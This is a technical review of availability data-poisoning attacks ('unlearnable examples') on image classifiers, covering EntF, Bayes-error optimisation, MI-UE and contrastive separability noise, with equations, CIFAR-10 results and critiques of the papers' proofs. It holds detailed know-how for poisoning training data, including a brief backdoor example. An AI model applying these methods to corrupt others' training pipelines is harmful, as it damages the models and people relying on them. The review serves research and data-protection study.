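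It is harder to show that the poisoned images have lost their value for training. Wen and colleagues compare the drop of 13.31 points with the effect of discarding 83% of the clean training data. By that comparison, 50,000 entangled images were about as useful for training the victim as 8,500 clean ones, so they lost much of their value but remained useful.

Results are similar when the victim trains on a mixture of clean and entangled images. In Wen's experiments, adding 40,000 entangled images to 10,000 clean ones raised accuracy only from 73.23% to 73.56%. When the victim had 40,000 clean images, adding 10,000 entangled ones lowered accuracy from 83.66% to 81.41%. A lack of information in the entangled images does not explain this drop.

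If overlap between classes causes the damage, undoing it should restore accuracy. Wen tested this with defences available to a victim who has no clean reference model. Removing images that lay close to images of another class raised accuracy only from 71.57% to 72.43%. Pulling each image back towards the centroid of its class raised it to 75.32%, still almost 10 points below the clean result. These defences are an imperfect test of the mechanism, because without a clean model the victim has to measure distances in a feature space that the poison may have distorted.

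Wen also replaced the inner maximisation of adversarial training with EntF-push, so that the victim trained against feature-space perturbations instead of output-loss ones. Accuracy was 86.84% on clean data and 72.99% on poisoned data. The defence may have failed because centroids are not very informative early in training, when the network has not yet learned to separate the classes. The attacker avoids this problem by computing the centroids only after the reference model has finished training.

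### Making the overlap itself the objective

EntF pursues overlap indirectly, through distances to centroids. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, instead maximise an estimate of the overlap. Their measure is the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier for a given distribution:

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[1 - \max_c\, p(c \mid x)\Big].$$

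Even a classifier that knows all the probabilities and always picks the likeliest class makes this many errors.

The earlier toy example shows how this objective differs from an error-maximising one. In its clean images, the pattern $z$ has class means of +1 and −1, and the Bayes error is 16%. Shifting $z$ against the label by 1 makes the two distributions coincide and raises the Bayes error to 50%. Shifting it by 3 moves the class means past each other to −2 and +2, which lowers the Bayes error to about 2%. An attacker who maximises a clean-trained classifier's loss chooses the shift of 3, while one who maximises the Bayes error chooses the shift of 1.

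With a finite set of images, the attacker has to estimate the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues do so by a weighted vote among the other images. Let $m$ be an embedding, here the feature extractor of a ResNet-18, and let $x'_i = x_i + \delta_i$. The weight of image $j$ in the vote on image $i$ falls with the distance between them:

$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|m(x'_i) - m(x'_j)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \hat p_i(c) = \frac{\sum_{j \ne i,\; y_j = c} s_{ij}}{\sum_{k \neq i} s_{ik}} .$$

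The attacker then uses projected gradient ascent to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \hat\beta = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_c\, \hat p_i(c).$$

An image contributes 0.1 to the average if frogs make up 90% of its weighted neighbours, 0.5 if its neighbours are half frogs and half cats, and zero if they are all frogs or all cats. The image's own label is not used in its own term, so moving a frog all the way into the cats gains the attacker nothing in that term. The EntF-pull objective, by contrast, keeps improving until the image reaches the centroid, and the EntF-push objective keeps improving however far the image moves.

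The drawback is that the perturbations depend on one another, because moving one image changes the vote on all its neighbours. The attacker therefore has to optimise the images jointly, and CIFAR-10 has about 1.25 billion pairs of training images.

The Bayes error estimate is very accurate on simple data. For two overlapping one-dimensional distributions with an exact Bayes error of 0.1427, Zhang and colleagues obtained 0.1426. When they perturbed points that form two interleaving half circles, the estimate rose from about 0.143 to 0.183 with a budget of 0.15 and to 0.189 with a budget of 0.25, and some points stopped before reaching the limit. On CIFAR-10, with the usual budget of 8/255, the estimate rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453, and a t-SNE plot shows the classes overlapping.

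### What the proof covers

The word "provably" in the title refers to the optimisation. Under the main theorem, projected gradient ascent with a small enough step size ends with $\hat\beta$ no lower than it was at the start. A corollary extends this to datasets in which some images must remain unaltered. Neither result guarantees a minimum increase or covers the accuracy of a trained network.

Even this modest guarantee has a gap. The proof uses a lemma about functions whose gradient changes smoothly, but the argument for applying the lemma only establishes that the gradient is bounded. With two classes, the contribution of one image is

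$$1 - \max(\hat p,\, 1-\hat p) = \tfrac12 - \big|\hat p - \tfrac12\big|,$$

which has a sharp peak at $\hat p = \tfrac12$, exactly where the attacker wants to go. Near the peak a step of fixed size can overshoot and lower the estimate. In practice small steps should make this harmless, and the measured increases on CIFAR-10 are large.

According to a separate theorem, $\hat\beta$ approaches the true Bayes error as the number of images $n$ grows. The error bound contains a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\sigma^d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, normally 512 for ResNet-18 features. With $\sigma = 1/2$, $n\sigma^d$ exceeds 1 only with more than $2^{512}$ images, roughly $10^{154}$. A larger $\sigma$ avoids this but increases another term in the bound. The theorem therefore gives little assurance that an estimate from 50,000 images is accurate.

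The embedding weakens the claim further. An embedding can discard information about an image but cannot add any, so the Bayes error of the embedded images is at least that of the original images. Two classes can overlap completely in one network's features and still be perfectly separable from their pixels. The error is therefore unavoidable only for a classifier that uses this embedding, and a victim trains its own. The attack does transfer in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained five architectures on fully poisoned CIFAR-10, and their clean accuracy was between 18% and 31%.

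A more basic problem would remain even with a perfect estimate, because the attack raises the Bayes error of the poisoned distribution, while the victim is tested on clean images. This Bayes error limits performance only on data like the poisoned data, though Zhang and colleagues treat it as a limit on the victim's performance in general. In the toy example, a shift of 0.9 leaves the class means at +0.1 and −0.1, and the Bayes error is 46%. The best rule is still to answer +1 when $z$ is positive, and a victim with enough data learns it and classifies 84% of clean images correctly, the same as without poison. A shift of 1.1 gives the same Bayes error but swaps the signs of the means, so the victim learns the opposite rule and classifies only 16% of clean images correctly.

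The CIFAR-10 results show the same mismatch. An estimated Bayes error of 0.2453 would allow about 75% accuracy on the poisoned distribution, yet the ResNet-18 victim classified only 28.12% of clean test images correctly. The overlap alone does not explain so large a drop, so the victim must also have learned something from the poisoned images that does not carry over to clean ones.

### Half clean, half poisoned

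Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with half of the images poisoned and compared them with a network trained on only the clean half. Training data is normally mixed like this when only some people protect their photographs.

| Training data | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean half alone | 91.16% |
| Clean half plus error-minimising noise | 92.51% |
| Clean half plus Bayes-error poison | 69.68% |

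Images with error-minimising noise slightly improved the victim's accuracy. Those with a raised Bayes error lowered it by more than 21 points, so a company would do better to leave these images out, if it could identify them. Error-minimising noise is more damaging when the attacker controls all the training data. Zhang and colleagues report 20.50% accuracy for a network trained entirely on images with this noise, compared with 28.12% for their own attack.

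A plausible explanation is that the clean half counters poisons that add a shortcut pattern, but not poisons that contradict the clean data. Clean images lack the added pattern, so the network has to learn real features to classify them, and these features also work on the poisoned half. An image labelled "frog" whose features resemble those of a cat is more like a mislabelled cat, and it interferes with what the network learns from clean cat images. If this is right, such a poison should act much like label noise, but Zhang and colleagues did not make that comparison.

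The average advantage over all the mixtures they tried is smaller. They report accuracy drops 8% larger than those from error-minimising noise and 9% larger than those from EntF. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EntF, because the victims used standard training. The corollary about mixed data also assumes that the optimisation includes the clean images, but someone protecting a few selfies cannot know which other photographs a company will add.

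## Attacks that tighten each class in feature space

An attacker can also draw the features of each class together and drive the classes apart. Although ordinary training works towards the same arrangement, Zhu and colleagues used it in an attack called mutual information unlearnable examples (MI-UE). A ResNet-18 trained on their poisoned images classified 9.95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, no better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy was 1.17%.

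### The MI-UE loss

Let $u_j = g(x_j+\delta_j)$ be the feature vector of a perturbed image, and let $\cos(u_j,u_k)$ be the cosine similarity of two such vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The attacker takes a batch of 512 images and lowers the average of

$$\ell_j = -\log\frac{\sum_{k:\,y_k=y_j} e^{\cos(u_j,u_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(u_j,u_k)/\tau}} \;+\; \zeta\,\log\Big(1+\sum_k \|u_j-u_k\|_2\Big),$$

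where every sum runs over the batch. (The formula in the paper has plain inner products, but its text describes cosine similarities. The two agree for vectors of length 1.)

In the similarity term, each image $k$ has a weight that grows with its similarity to image $j$, and the fraction is the share of the total weight held by images of $j$'s own class. This share rises as $j$ becomes more similar to its own class and falls as it becomes more similar to other classes. If the loss rewarded only similarity within a class, the attacker could minimize it by giving all images the same features. With this term, doing so on CIFAR-10 would leave each class with about a tenth of the weight and the term at $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, the loss of a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability.

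The temperature $\tau$, which Zhu and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how much a difference in similarity affects the loss. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 to its own class and 0.4 to each of the other nine. At a temperature of 1, its own class gets 15% of the weight. At 0.1 it gets 94%, and most of the remaining loss comes from the most similar wrong-class images.

For vectors of length 1 and $\sigma^2 = \tau$, this share is almost the same as the weighted vote that Zhang and colleagues use to estimate the Bayes error. Their attack makes the vote as divided as possible, while MI-UE makes it unanimous for the correct class.

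The distance term has a small weight, $\zeta = 0.1$, and the logarithm weakens it further. Halving every distance in the batch lowers the weighted term by only about $0.1 \times \log 2 \approx 0.07$. As printed, the term also covers the whole batch, so it pulls different classes together, which works slightly against the similarity term. Zhu and colleagues rely mainly on cosine similarity because normalisation layers rescale features, which can undo a reduction in distance. The attack does almost as much damage without the distance term.

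The attacker alternates between training the reference model and updating the perturbations for 100 rounds. In each round, the reference model first trains on the perturbed images with ordinary cross-entropy, as a victim would. The attacker then freezes the model and uses PGD to lower the MI-UE loss. Images in a batch affect one another's loss, so the attacker perturbs them together. A batch has only about 131,000 pairs of images, compared with 1.25 billion in the whole training set, but the computation still takes about one and a half times as long as generating error-minimising noise. For 100 classes of ImageNet, it took 45 hours on one GPU.

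### Covariance and mutual information

Zhu and colleagues derive the attack from mutual information. Let $U = g(X)$ be the features of a clean image and $U' = g(X')$ those of its poisoned version. Their mutual information is

$$I(U,U') = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(U,U')}{p(U)\,p(U')}\right] = H(U') - H(U' \mid U).$$

The entropy $H(U')$ measures how uncertain the poisoned features are, and $H(U' \mid U)$ measures the uncertainty that remains once the clean features are known. Mutual information is zero if the clean and poisoned features are independent.

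The other quantity in the theorem is the within-class covariance,

$$\Sigma_y = \mathbb{E}\big[(U'-\mu'_y)(U'-\mu'_y)^\top \mid Y=y\big],$$

where $\mu'_y$ is the average poisoned feature vector of class $y$. Its determinant is small when the class forms a compact cloud. The theorem assumes that the poisoned features of each class roughly follow a Gaussian distribution with this covariance, to within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\varepsilon$ (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are). It then gives the bound

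$$I(U,U') \le \tfrac{d}{2}\log(2\pi e) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_Y \log\det\Sigma_Y + H(U' \mid U) + \mathbb{E}_Y C_Y\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of features. In words, the mutual information cannot exceed a sum in which one term shrinks as the classes tighten. Zhu and colleagues treat the other terms as constant and conclude that tightening the classes lowers the mutual information.

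The Gaussian assumption is doubtful because a ResNet-18's features are never negative. Zhu and colleagues reply that normalisation layers give features a covariance structure similar to a Gaussian's, and that $\Sigma_Y$ still appears in the bound if the match is imperfect. But the allowance for an imperfect match fails because the factor $C_Y$ grows with the largest value of $|\log p|$, where $p$ is the density of the class's features. The divergence is finite only if this density is positive almost everywhere, and such a density must come arbitrarily close to zero. That makes $C_Y$ infinite, so the bound is vacuous for any $\varepsilon$ above zero.

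This problem is easy to repair, because the Gaussian has the greatest entropy of all distributions with a given covariance. No assumption about the shape of the distribution is needed to show that

$$I(U,U') \le \log 10 + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_Y \log\big((2\pi e)^d \det\Sigma_Y\big) - H(U' \mid U)$$

for ten classes. The $\log 10$ allows for what the features reveal about the label, which the original proof leaves out. The conditional entropy now has a minus sign, as it does in the proof, although the published theorem adds it.

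The sign matters because the conditional entropy is not constant. Zhu and colleagues argue that it is fixed once the attacker's poisoning method and the victim's training method are chosen. But tightening the classes means changing the perturbations, which can also change the conditional entropy. Suppose the attacker shrinks every class to half its size around its centroid, without otherwise rearranging it. The covariance term and the conditional entropy both fall by $\log 2$ for each feature, so the mutual information between clean and poisoned features stays the same. If there is a single Gaussian feature, and its clean and poisoned values have a correlation of 0.9 within a class, their mutual information within that class is 0.83 nats however widely the poisoned values are spread.

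The argument works under the stronger assumption that a poisoned feature is a multiple of the clean one plus independent noise of fixed size. If the standard deviation is 1 for the clean feature and 0.5 for the noise, halving the multiplier from 1 to 0.5 lowers the mutual information from 0.80 to 0.35. Here tightening removes information about the clean image without changing the noise. Only experiments can show whether MI-UE does this in a real network. In the paper's estimates, it lowers mutual information more than any other attack tested.

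A separate theorem in the paper gives an upper bound on the victim model's error on clean data, and the bound rises as mutual information falls. A higher bound allows more error but does not guarantee it, so even a proven fall in mutual information would not show that the attack does damage. The theory is best read as motivation for the loss, and the evidence that the attack works comes from the experiments.

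### Separating the noise itself

An earlier attack, from *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2022), applied the same idea to the perturbations instead of the features. It was designed to also work when the victim first trains without labels. A common method for such training is SimCLR, a form of contrastive learning. It makes two randomly altered copies of each image and trains the network to give them similar features while keeping the features of different images apart. The victim then uses labels to fit a linear head to the trained network's features.

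Error-minimising noise hardly affects a network trained with contrastive learning. A pattern shared by all frog images does not help to tell one frog image from another, so the network probably still has to learn what the images contain. Noise optimised to lower the contrastive loss harms contrastive learning but leaves ordinary supervised training almost unaffected.

Ren and colleagues therefore add a class-separability term to the contrastive loss. Let $\bar\delta_a$ be the average perturbation of class $a$, and let $r_a$ be the average distance of that class's perturbations from it. With $M$ classes, the term is

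$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CSD}} = \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{a \neq b}\frac{r_a + r_b}{\|\bar\delta_a-\bar\delta_b\|_2}.$$

This term falls when the perturbations within each class become more alike or when the class averages move apart. It measures distances between pixel patterns, so it depends on neither the images nor the network. Doubling all the perturbations does not change it, so it shapes the pattern without favouring a stronger one. It would reach zero if all images of a class received the same perturbation and different classes received different ones. The contrastive term works against this by favouring detail specific to each image.

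The attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CSD}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}$ is the contrastive loss and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The reference model trains on the contrastive loss alone, and its updates alternate with updates to the perturbations. In the SimCLR version, 20 PGD steps follow every fifth of a pass through the training data. Over 40 passes this comes to 4,000 steps per image, four times as many as MI-UE takes.

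The CIFAR-10 results of Ren and colleagues show what the separability term adds.

| Poison | Clean accuracy, supervised training | Clean accuracy, SimCLR and a linear head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.79% | 90.04% |
| Error-minimising noise | 14.74% | 89.79% |
| Contrastive noise | 92.86% | 47.78% |
| Contrastive noise with separability term | 10.67% | 52.38% |

Contrastive noise alone barely affects supervised training, but when the attacker adds the separability term, the victim's accuracy falls close to chance. The term also weakens the attack against contrastive learning, by less than five points with SimCLR but by 19 points with MoCo, another contrastive method. Plots of the perturbations fit these results, since the classes are mixed together without the term and form separate clusters with it.

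The separated noise also works on images other than those it was made for. When Ren and colleagues shuffled the perturbations among images of the same class, the accuracy of a supervised victim rose from 15.88% to 30.74% for error-minimising noise, but stayed near 10% for theirs. They also added perturbations made for CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles to photographs of house numbers, and a network trained on those photographs reached 9.77% accuracy. The damage evidently does not depend on a close relation between the perturbation and what the image shows. If the second dataset is larger, the attacker can average pairs of existing perturbations to make new ones, as Ren and colleagues explain in the published version of 2023. The average of two perturbations within the poison budget is also within it.

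MI-UE can also work against contrastive learning. Zhu and colleagues made a version with stronger image augmentation, which left a SimCLR victim with 52.84% accuracy, compared with 56.32% for Ren and colleagues' attack in the same test. *MTL-UE* (2025) extends the idea to networks that learn several tasks at once, using noise that reduces variation within classes and moves the classes further apart.

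### Why an easier dataset can do harm

Tightening classes can either help or harm a victim model. When Wen moved each image towards its own class centroid, the victim's clean accuracy rose. MI-UE moves features in much the same direction but sharply lowers the victim's accuracy.

The most likely reason for the difference is the reference model. Wen used a fixed network that had learned robust features from clean images. To move a frog closer to other frogs in that network's feature space, PGD probably had to strengthen features that real frogs share, which a victim can also use on clean images. The reference model in MI-UE trains on perturbed images from the first rounds, so its main feature for a class can become a pattern that no real frog has. The victims also differed, because Wen's used adversarial training, which makes faint patterns less useful. A cleaner test would use the MI-UE loss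 with a fixed reference model trained on clean images, then train a standard victim on the perturbed images, but Zhu and colleagues do not report one.

A pattern added to poisoned images does harm because the victim learns to rely on it and clean images lack it. Tightening each class increases this reliance. Suppose the victim can use two numbers, one measuring an image's real content and the other measuring the added pattern. The content number has class means of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and would give 84% accuracy alone. The pattern number has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for both classes in clean images, but the attacker moves its class means to +2 and −2 in poisoned images.

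If the two numbers vary independently within each class, the best classifier for the poisoned data weights each by its class mean divided by its variance. The pattern then has twice the weight of the real content. On clean images, where the pattern is only noise, accuracy falls to 67%. If the attacker also halves the pattern's standard deviation within each poisoned class, its weight rises to eight times that of the content, and clean accuracy falls to 55%. The content of the images is the same in both cases, but the classifier gives it less weight relative to the pattern.

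Tightening attacks make the poisoned dataset easier to learn than the clean one, whereas mixing attacks make it harder. Under tightening, the victim model does well in training by relying on cues that are missing at test time.

MI-UE's images are easy to separate. A linear classifier fits 99.91% of them, about the same share as with error-minimising noise. An attacker can get this kind of separation without a deep reference model, since *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* makes unlearnable images using only linear classifiers.

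Easy separation is only part of the explanation, however. A linear classifier trained on MI-UE images reached 36.60% accuracy on clean images, close to the 39.13% it reached when trained on clean data. Zhu and colleagues argue that a small change to the pixels stays small in a linear model, whereas a deep feature extractor can amplify it. The plain three-layer network reaches 62.12% accuracy without poison. It reached 56.55% when trained on the images of Ren and colleagues but only 14.16% when trained on MI-UE images, although a linear classifier separates both sets almost perfectly. Tightening the features may therefore have an effect that tightening the noise does not, but the two attacks also train their reference models differently.

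Zhu and colleagues also perturbed only the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. The victim's accuracy on clean aeroplanes fell from 95.9% to 0.0%, while its accuracy on the other nine classes rose slightly, from 94.3% to 95.1%. The victim had apparently learned that an image without the pattern was not an aeroplane. Error-minimising noise and error-maximising poisons had nearly the same effect, so the effect is not specific to tightening. The attacker perturbed every aeroplane in the training set in all these tests. If some had been left unaltered, the victim would have needed to learn what aeroplanes look like to classify them correctly. Similarly, a person who wants to protect their face this way would need the pattern on nearly every photograph of them that a company collects.

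## When the two objectives agree and when they differ

With a robust reference model on CIFAR-10, Wen's attacks did about as much damage with cross-entropy as with centroid distances. MI-UE makes the features within each class cluster more tightly, and error-minimising noise also makes classes easy to tell apart. So an output-loss objective and a feature-space objective can lead to similar perturbations. Whether they do depends largely on the reference model's last layer, and can be worked out algebraically from that layer's weights.

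### Directions the head ignores

Let $z = g(x+\delta)$ be the feature vector of the perturbed image, and let $G$ be the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient that PGD uses is

$$\nabla_x J = G^\top \nabla_z J .$$

The matrix $G$ is the same for every objective, so any difference comes from the feature gradient $\nabla_z J$. Because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, two objectives produce the same step if their feature gradients point the same way, even if the gradients differ greatly in length.

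For the output loss, let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the head weights $w_c$, $p$ the vector of predicted probabilities, and $e$ the one-hot label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The derivative with respect to the scores is $p - e$, so

$$\nabla_z L = W^\top (p-e) = \sum_{c \neq y} p_c\,(w_c - w_y).$$

The second form follows because the probabilities sum to 1. It writes the gradient as a linear combination of the differences $w_c - w_y$, of which there are $C-1$ for $C$ classes. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 features, but the gradient of its output loss lies in a subspace of at most 9 dimensions. The feature vector can move any distance in the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 503, without changing the loss, because moving orthogonally to the subspace changes every score by the same amount and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

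The squared distance from a centroid has the gradient $2(z-\mu)$, which can point anywhere. One can split $z-\mu_y$ into a part $a$ within the nine directions and a part $r$ at right angles to them, so that

$$\|z-\mu_y\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|r\|^2 .$$

Only $a$ affects the output loss, but the distance counts both parts equally. If images deviated from their centroid by the same amount in all 512 directions, $a$ would account for less than 2% of the squared distance. An attacker using EntF-push would then start by moving features almost entirely in directions that don't affect the reference model's predictions. Real deviations are less even, so $a$'s share could be much larger.

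Movement in feature space that does not change the reference head's output may still help the attack, because the victim trains its own feature extractor and head and could learn from it.

### Equal distances, unequal losses

A small example shows how far the objectives can diverge. Suppose a problem has three classes and three features, with class centroids $(2,0,0)$, $(-1,1.732,0)$ and $(-1,-1.732,0)$. The head uses these centroids as its weights and has no offsets. An image of the first class starts at the class centroid, where its scores are 4, −2 and −2 and its loss is $\log(1+2e^{-6}) \approx 0.0049$. The attacker can move the image's feature vector by a distance of 2.

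| Feature vector | Distance from own centroid | Distance to nearest other centroid | Output loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0), the start | 0 | 3.46 | 0.0049 |
| (2, 0, 2) | 2 | 4.00 | 0.0049 |
| (4, 0, 0) | 2 | 5.29 | 0.000012 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2.00 | 1.099 |
| (0.27, 1, 0) | 2 | 1.46 | 1.283 |

All four moves score equally under EntF-push. The move to $(2,0,2)$ leaves the output loss unchanged because it changes only the third feature, which has no weight in the head. The move to $(4,0,0)$ takes the image away from its own centroid but also further from the other two, and the network gives the correct class a higher probability than before. An attacker who wanted to *minimise* the output loss would choose this move. At the origin, the network gives all three classes equal probability. The last move goes directly towards the second centroid, and the network gives that class a probability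 of 70%. Moving an image away from its own centroid therefore does not necessarily cause it to be misclassified.

Pulling towards another centroid matches the output-loss objective much better. Among moves of length 2, the one that raises the loss most is only about two degrees from the direction of another centroid, and it gives a loss of 1.286, compared with 1.283 for moving straight towards that centroid.

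The gradients at the starting point also differ. The squared distance from the image's own centroid has zero gradient there, so EntF-push needs some initial deviation to have a direction. The output loss has a small but nonzero gradient, $(-0.015, 0, 0)$, which points midway between the two other classes. Once the image moves towards one of them, the probability of that class grows and the gradient turns towards it.

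### Neural collapse

The centroids in the example are arranged as in neural collapse, which occurs late in training when the features of each class gather at its centroid. The cosine between any two centroids, measured from their common mean $\bar\mu$, is then $-1/(C-1)$ (−1/2 with three classes, −1/9 with ten). The head weights also align with the centroids, so that $w_c = \alpha(\mu_c - \bar\mu)$ for some positive $\alpha$.

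Let $d_c = \|z-\mu_c\|$, and assume that the offsets in the head only correct for the common mean. The difference between two scores is then

$$s_c - s_y = \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,(d_y^2 - d_c^2),$$

and the output loss becomes

$$L = \log\Big(1+\sum_{c\neq y} e^{\frac{\alpha}{2}(d_y^2-d_c^2)}\Big).$$

Under neural collapse, the output loss is thus a function of distances to centroids. It depends on the distance to the correct centroid relative to the distances to the others, whereas EntF-push uses only the distance to the correct centroid and EntF-pull only the distance to one other centroid. This accounts for every row of the table, with $\alpha = 1$. The move to $(2,0,2)$ adds 4 to all three squared distances, so these cancel and the loss stays the same. The move to $(4,0,0)$ adds 4 to the squared distance from the correct centroid but 16 to each of the others, so the loss falls.

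The formula requires only that the head be aligned with the class centroids, so it also holds for perturbed images whose features are far from every centroid. How tightly the features cluster around the centroids affects where the attack starts. If an image starts at its own centroid and the network is almost certain of the correct class, the attacker lowers the cross-entropy on a chosen wrong class $c$ by moving the features along $w_c - w_y$, which equals $\alpha(\mu_c - \mu_y)$. This direction points from the image's features to the centroid of $c$, so class-targeted cross-entropy and a pull towards the same class begin with the same PGD step.

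The two objectives differ only once the image's features reach the centroid. The feature-space objective is at its minimum there, but the cross-entropy on the target class keeps falling beyond that point. In the example, the cross-entropy is 0.0049 at the second centroid and 0.000012 at twice that vector.

Wen's results fit this account. Untargeted cross-entropy mostly favours the most probable wrong class. Under neural collapse, this is the class with the nearest centroid, which is also the destination class in EntF-pull. The two attacks did almost equal damage, whereas ADVIN, which also uses cross-entropy but fixes the destinations in advance, did none. The destination may therefore matter more than whether the objective is a loss or a distance, although ADVIN may differ from the other attacks in other ways. In Fowl and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, fixed destinations did far more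 damage than untargeted cross-entropy, but the reference model and victims used standard training.

It is unclear how closely real reference models approach neural collapse. An adversarially trained model usually still makes errors on its training data, so the theory may describe Wen's reference model only loosely.

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, looked for the clustering in a deep residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with a backdoor. The attacker had added a small trigger pattern to some training images and relabelled them as another class. These altered images were indistinguishable from clean images of their true class in a plot based on the raw pixels, but they gathered towards the centroid of their new class in a plot based on the penultimate features. Training on the output loss alone had moved them there. However, the clean classes were visibly more spread out than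 the altered images, and Granziol did not work out how much this spread matters.

A similar argument links error-minimising noise to the similarity term of MI-UE, which lowers the negative logarithm of an image's similarity share for its own class. If each class has collapsed to a single point and a batch contains equally many images of each, this share becomes

$$\frac{e^{\cos(z,\mu_y)/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{\cos(z,\mu_c)/\tau}} .$$

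This is a softmax probability from a head whose weights are the centroids, rescaled to equal length. The similarity term is then a cross-entropy loss too, but it differs from the network's own loss in two ways. Cosine similarity does not depend on the length of the feature vector, so the move to $(4,0,0)$ would gain the attacker nothing. It also changes when the features move in directions that the head does not use. At $(2,0,2)$ the similarity to the image's own centroid is 0.71 instead of 1, although the output loss is unchanged. An attacker using MI-UE would therefore pull such an image back, while one using cross-entropy would leave it there.

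### Removing and adding terms on CIFAR-10

The algebra concerns a fixed reference model, but the victim is a different network, so the objective's effect on the victim's accuracy has to be measured experimentally. Zhu and colleagues removed each term of the MI-UE loss in turn. The table gives the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 victim, with their figures for error-minimising noise for comparison.

| Poison | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 100 classes of ImageNet |
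|---|---|---|---|
| Full MI-UE loss | 9.95% | 1.17% | 1.03% |
| Without the distance term | 10.09% | 2.52% | 1.46% |
| Without the similarity term | 51.65% | 26.72% | 23.38% |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.17% | 2.09% | 1.26% |

On CIFAR-10, the distance term makes no measurable difference. Accuracy with and without it differs by 0.14 points, less than the standard error of about 0.3 points for an accuracy of 10% on 10,000 test images. Both victim models are also no better than guessing, so a stronger attack would hardly show in this test. Too much weight on the distance term does weaken the attack. Clean accuracy was 10.31% when the weight was raised from 0.1 to 1, but 45.90% when it was raised to 10.

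Zhu and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity is a better measure than distance, but removing the similarity term also removes the labels from the objective. The remaining distance term pulls all classes together, and nothing separates them. A fairer test would use distances to tighten each class and push different classes apart. Even so, the objective without labels lowered accuracy from 94.45% to 51.65%. Some label information may have entered through the reference model, which is trained on the labels.

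These ablations compare one feature-space objective with another. Comparing MI-UE with error-minimising noise contrasts feature space and output loss more directly, because both methods alternate between training the reference model on cross-entropy and updating the perturbations. Their schedules differ, however, and MI-UE's 100 rounds take about one and a half times as long.

The extra computation does not explain the advantage of MI-UE. With 50 rounds, which should take less time than generating error-minimising noise, MI-UE reduced the victim model's accuracy to 10.25% on CIFAR-10 and 1.66% on CIFAR-100. With 20 rounds, accuracy was 15.39% and 3.23%, so on CIFAR-100 MI-UE did slightly less damage than error-minimising noise. The choice of objective seems to matter on CIFAR-10, but on the datasets with 100 classes both attacks bring accuracy so close to the 1% expected from guessing that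 they can differ only slightly.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues kept the output loss and added a feature-space penalty to it. The penalty is an estimate of the mutual information between clean and poisoned features. A small extra network $T$ learns to give high scores to the clean and poisoned versions of the same image and low scores to mismatched pairs. The estimate is

$$\hat I = \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[e^{T}],$$

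which at its best approaches the mutual information from below. The attacker updates the perturbations to lower this estimate as well as to lower the cross-entropy (for error-minimising noise) or raise it (for error-maximising poisons).

| Poison | Clean accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 24.17% | 0.640 |
| with the penalty | 15.62% | 0.534 |
| Error-maximising poison | 11.21% | 0.587 |
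| with the penalty | 10.01% | 0.518 |

The mutual information in the table comes from a separate histogram-based estimator, so the attacker did not merely fool the extra network. The penalty clearly helped error-minimising noise. Error-maximising poisons had already brought the victim close to random guessing, so their gain of 1.2 points is weak evidence either way.

The penalty also adds a second network to the attack, so some of the improvement might come from optimising against two networks or from the additional computation. An extra network trained on a different task would be a suitable control, but the comparison does not include one. Lower mutual information also does not always go with lower accuracy. Error-minimising noise with the penalty has lower mutual information than plain error-maximising poison, but leaves the victim more accurate.

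### Swapping the loss on point clouds

The clearest example of replacing an output loss with a feature loss comes from three-dimensional data. In *Toward Availability Attacks in 3D Point Clouds*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) poisoned classifiers of point clouds, which represent an object by points on its surface. Each object has 1,024 points with three coordinates each, or 3,072 numbers, as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Their main dataset, ModelNet40, contains 9,843 training objects in 40 categories.

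A fixed limit on each coordinate tends to leave stray points that a person can see. The alternative is to penalise the Chamfer distance $D$. For every point in one cloud, this takes the squared distance to the nearest point in the other cloud, averages the results, and adds the same average taken in the opposite direction. Error-minimising noise with this penalty minimises

$$L(\theta,\delta) + \beta D(\delta)$$

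over the weights of the reference model and the perturbations.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the best solution may contain almost no noise. The attacker always has the option of leaving the data unaltered and fitting a network to it, for a total of $L_{\text{clean}}$, the lowest possible loss on clean data. The optimum cannot be worse than this, so its noise satisfies

$$D(\delta^*) \le \frac{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{poisoned}}}{\beta},$$

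where $L_{\text{poisoned}}$ is the lowest loss that any allowed noise makes possible. If a network can fit the clean data almost perfectly, $L_{\text{clean}}$ is near zero and so is the bound. With a fixed limit, PGD discards the size of the gradient, so even a tiny cross-entropy gradient still determines the step. With a penalty the two gradients are added, and the penalty can outweigh cross-entropy once the loss is small.

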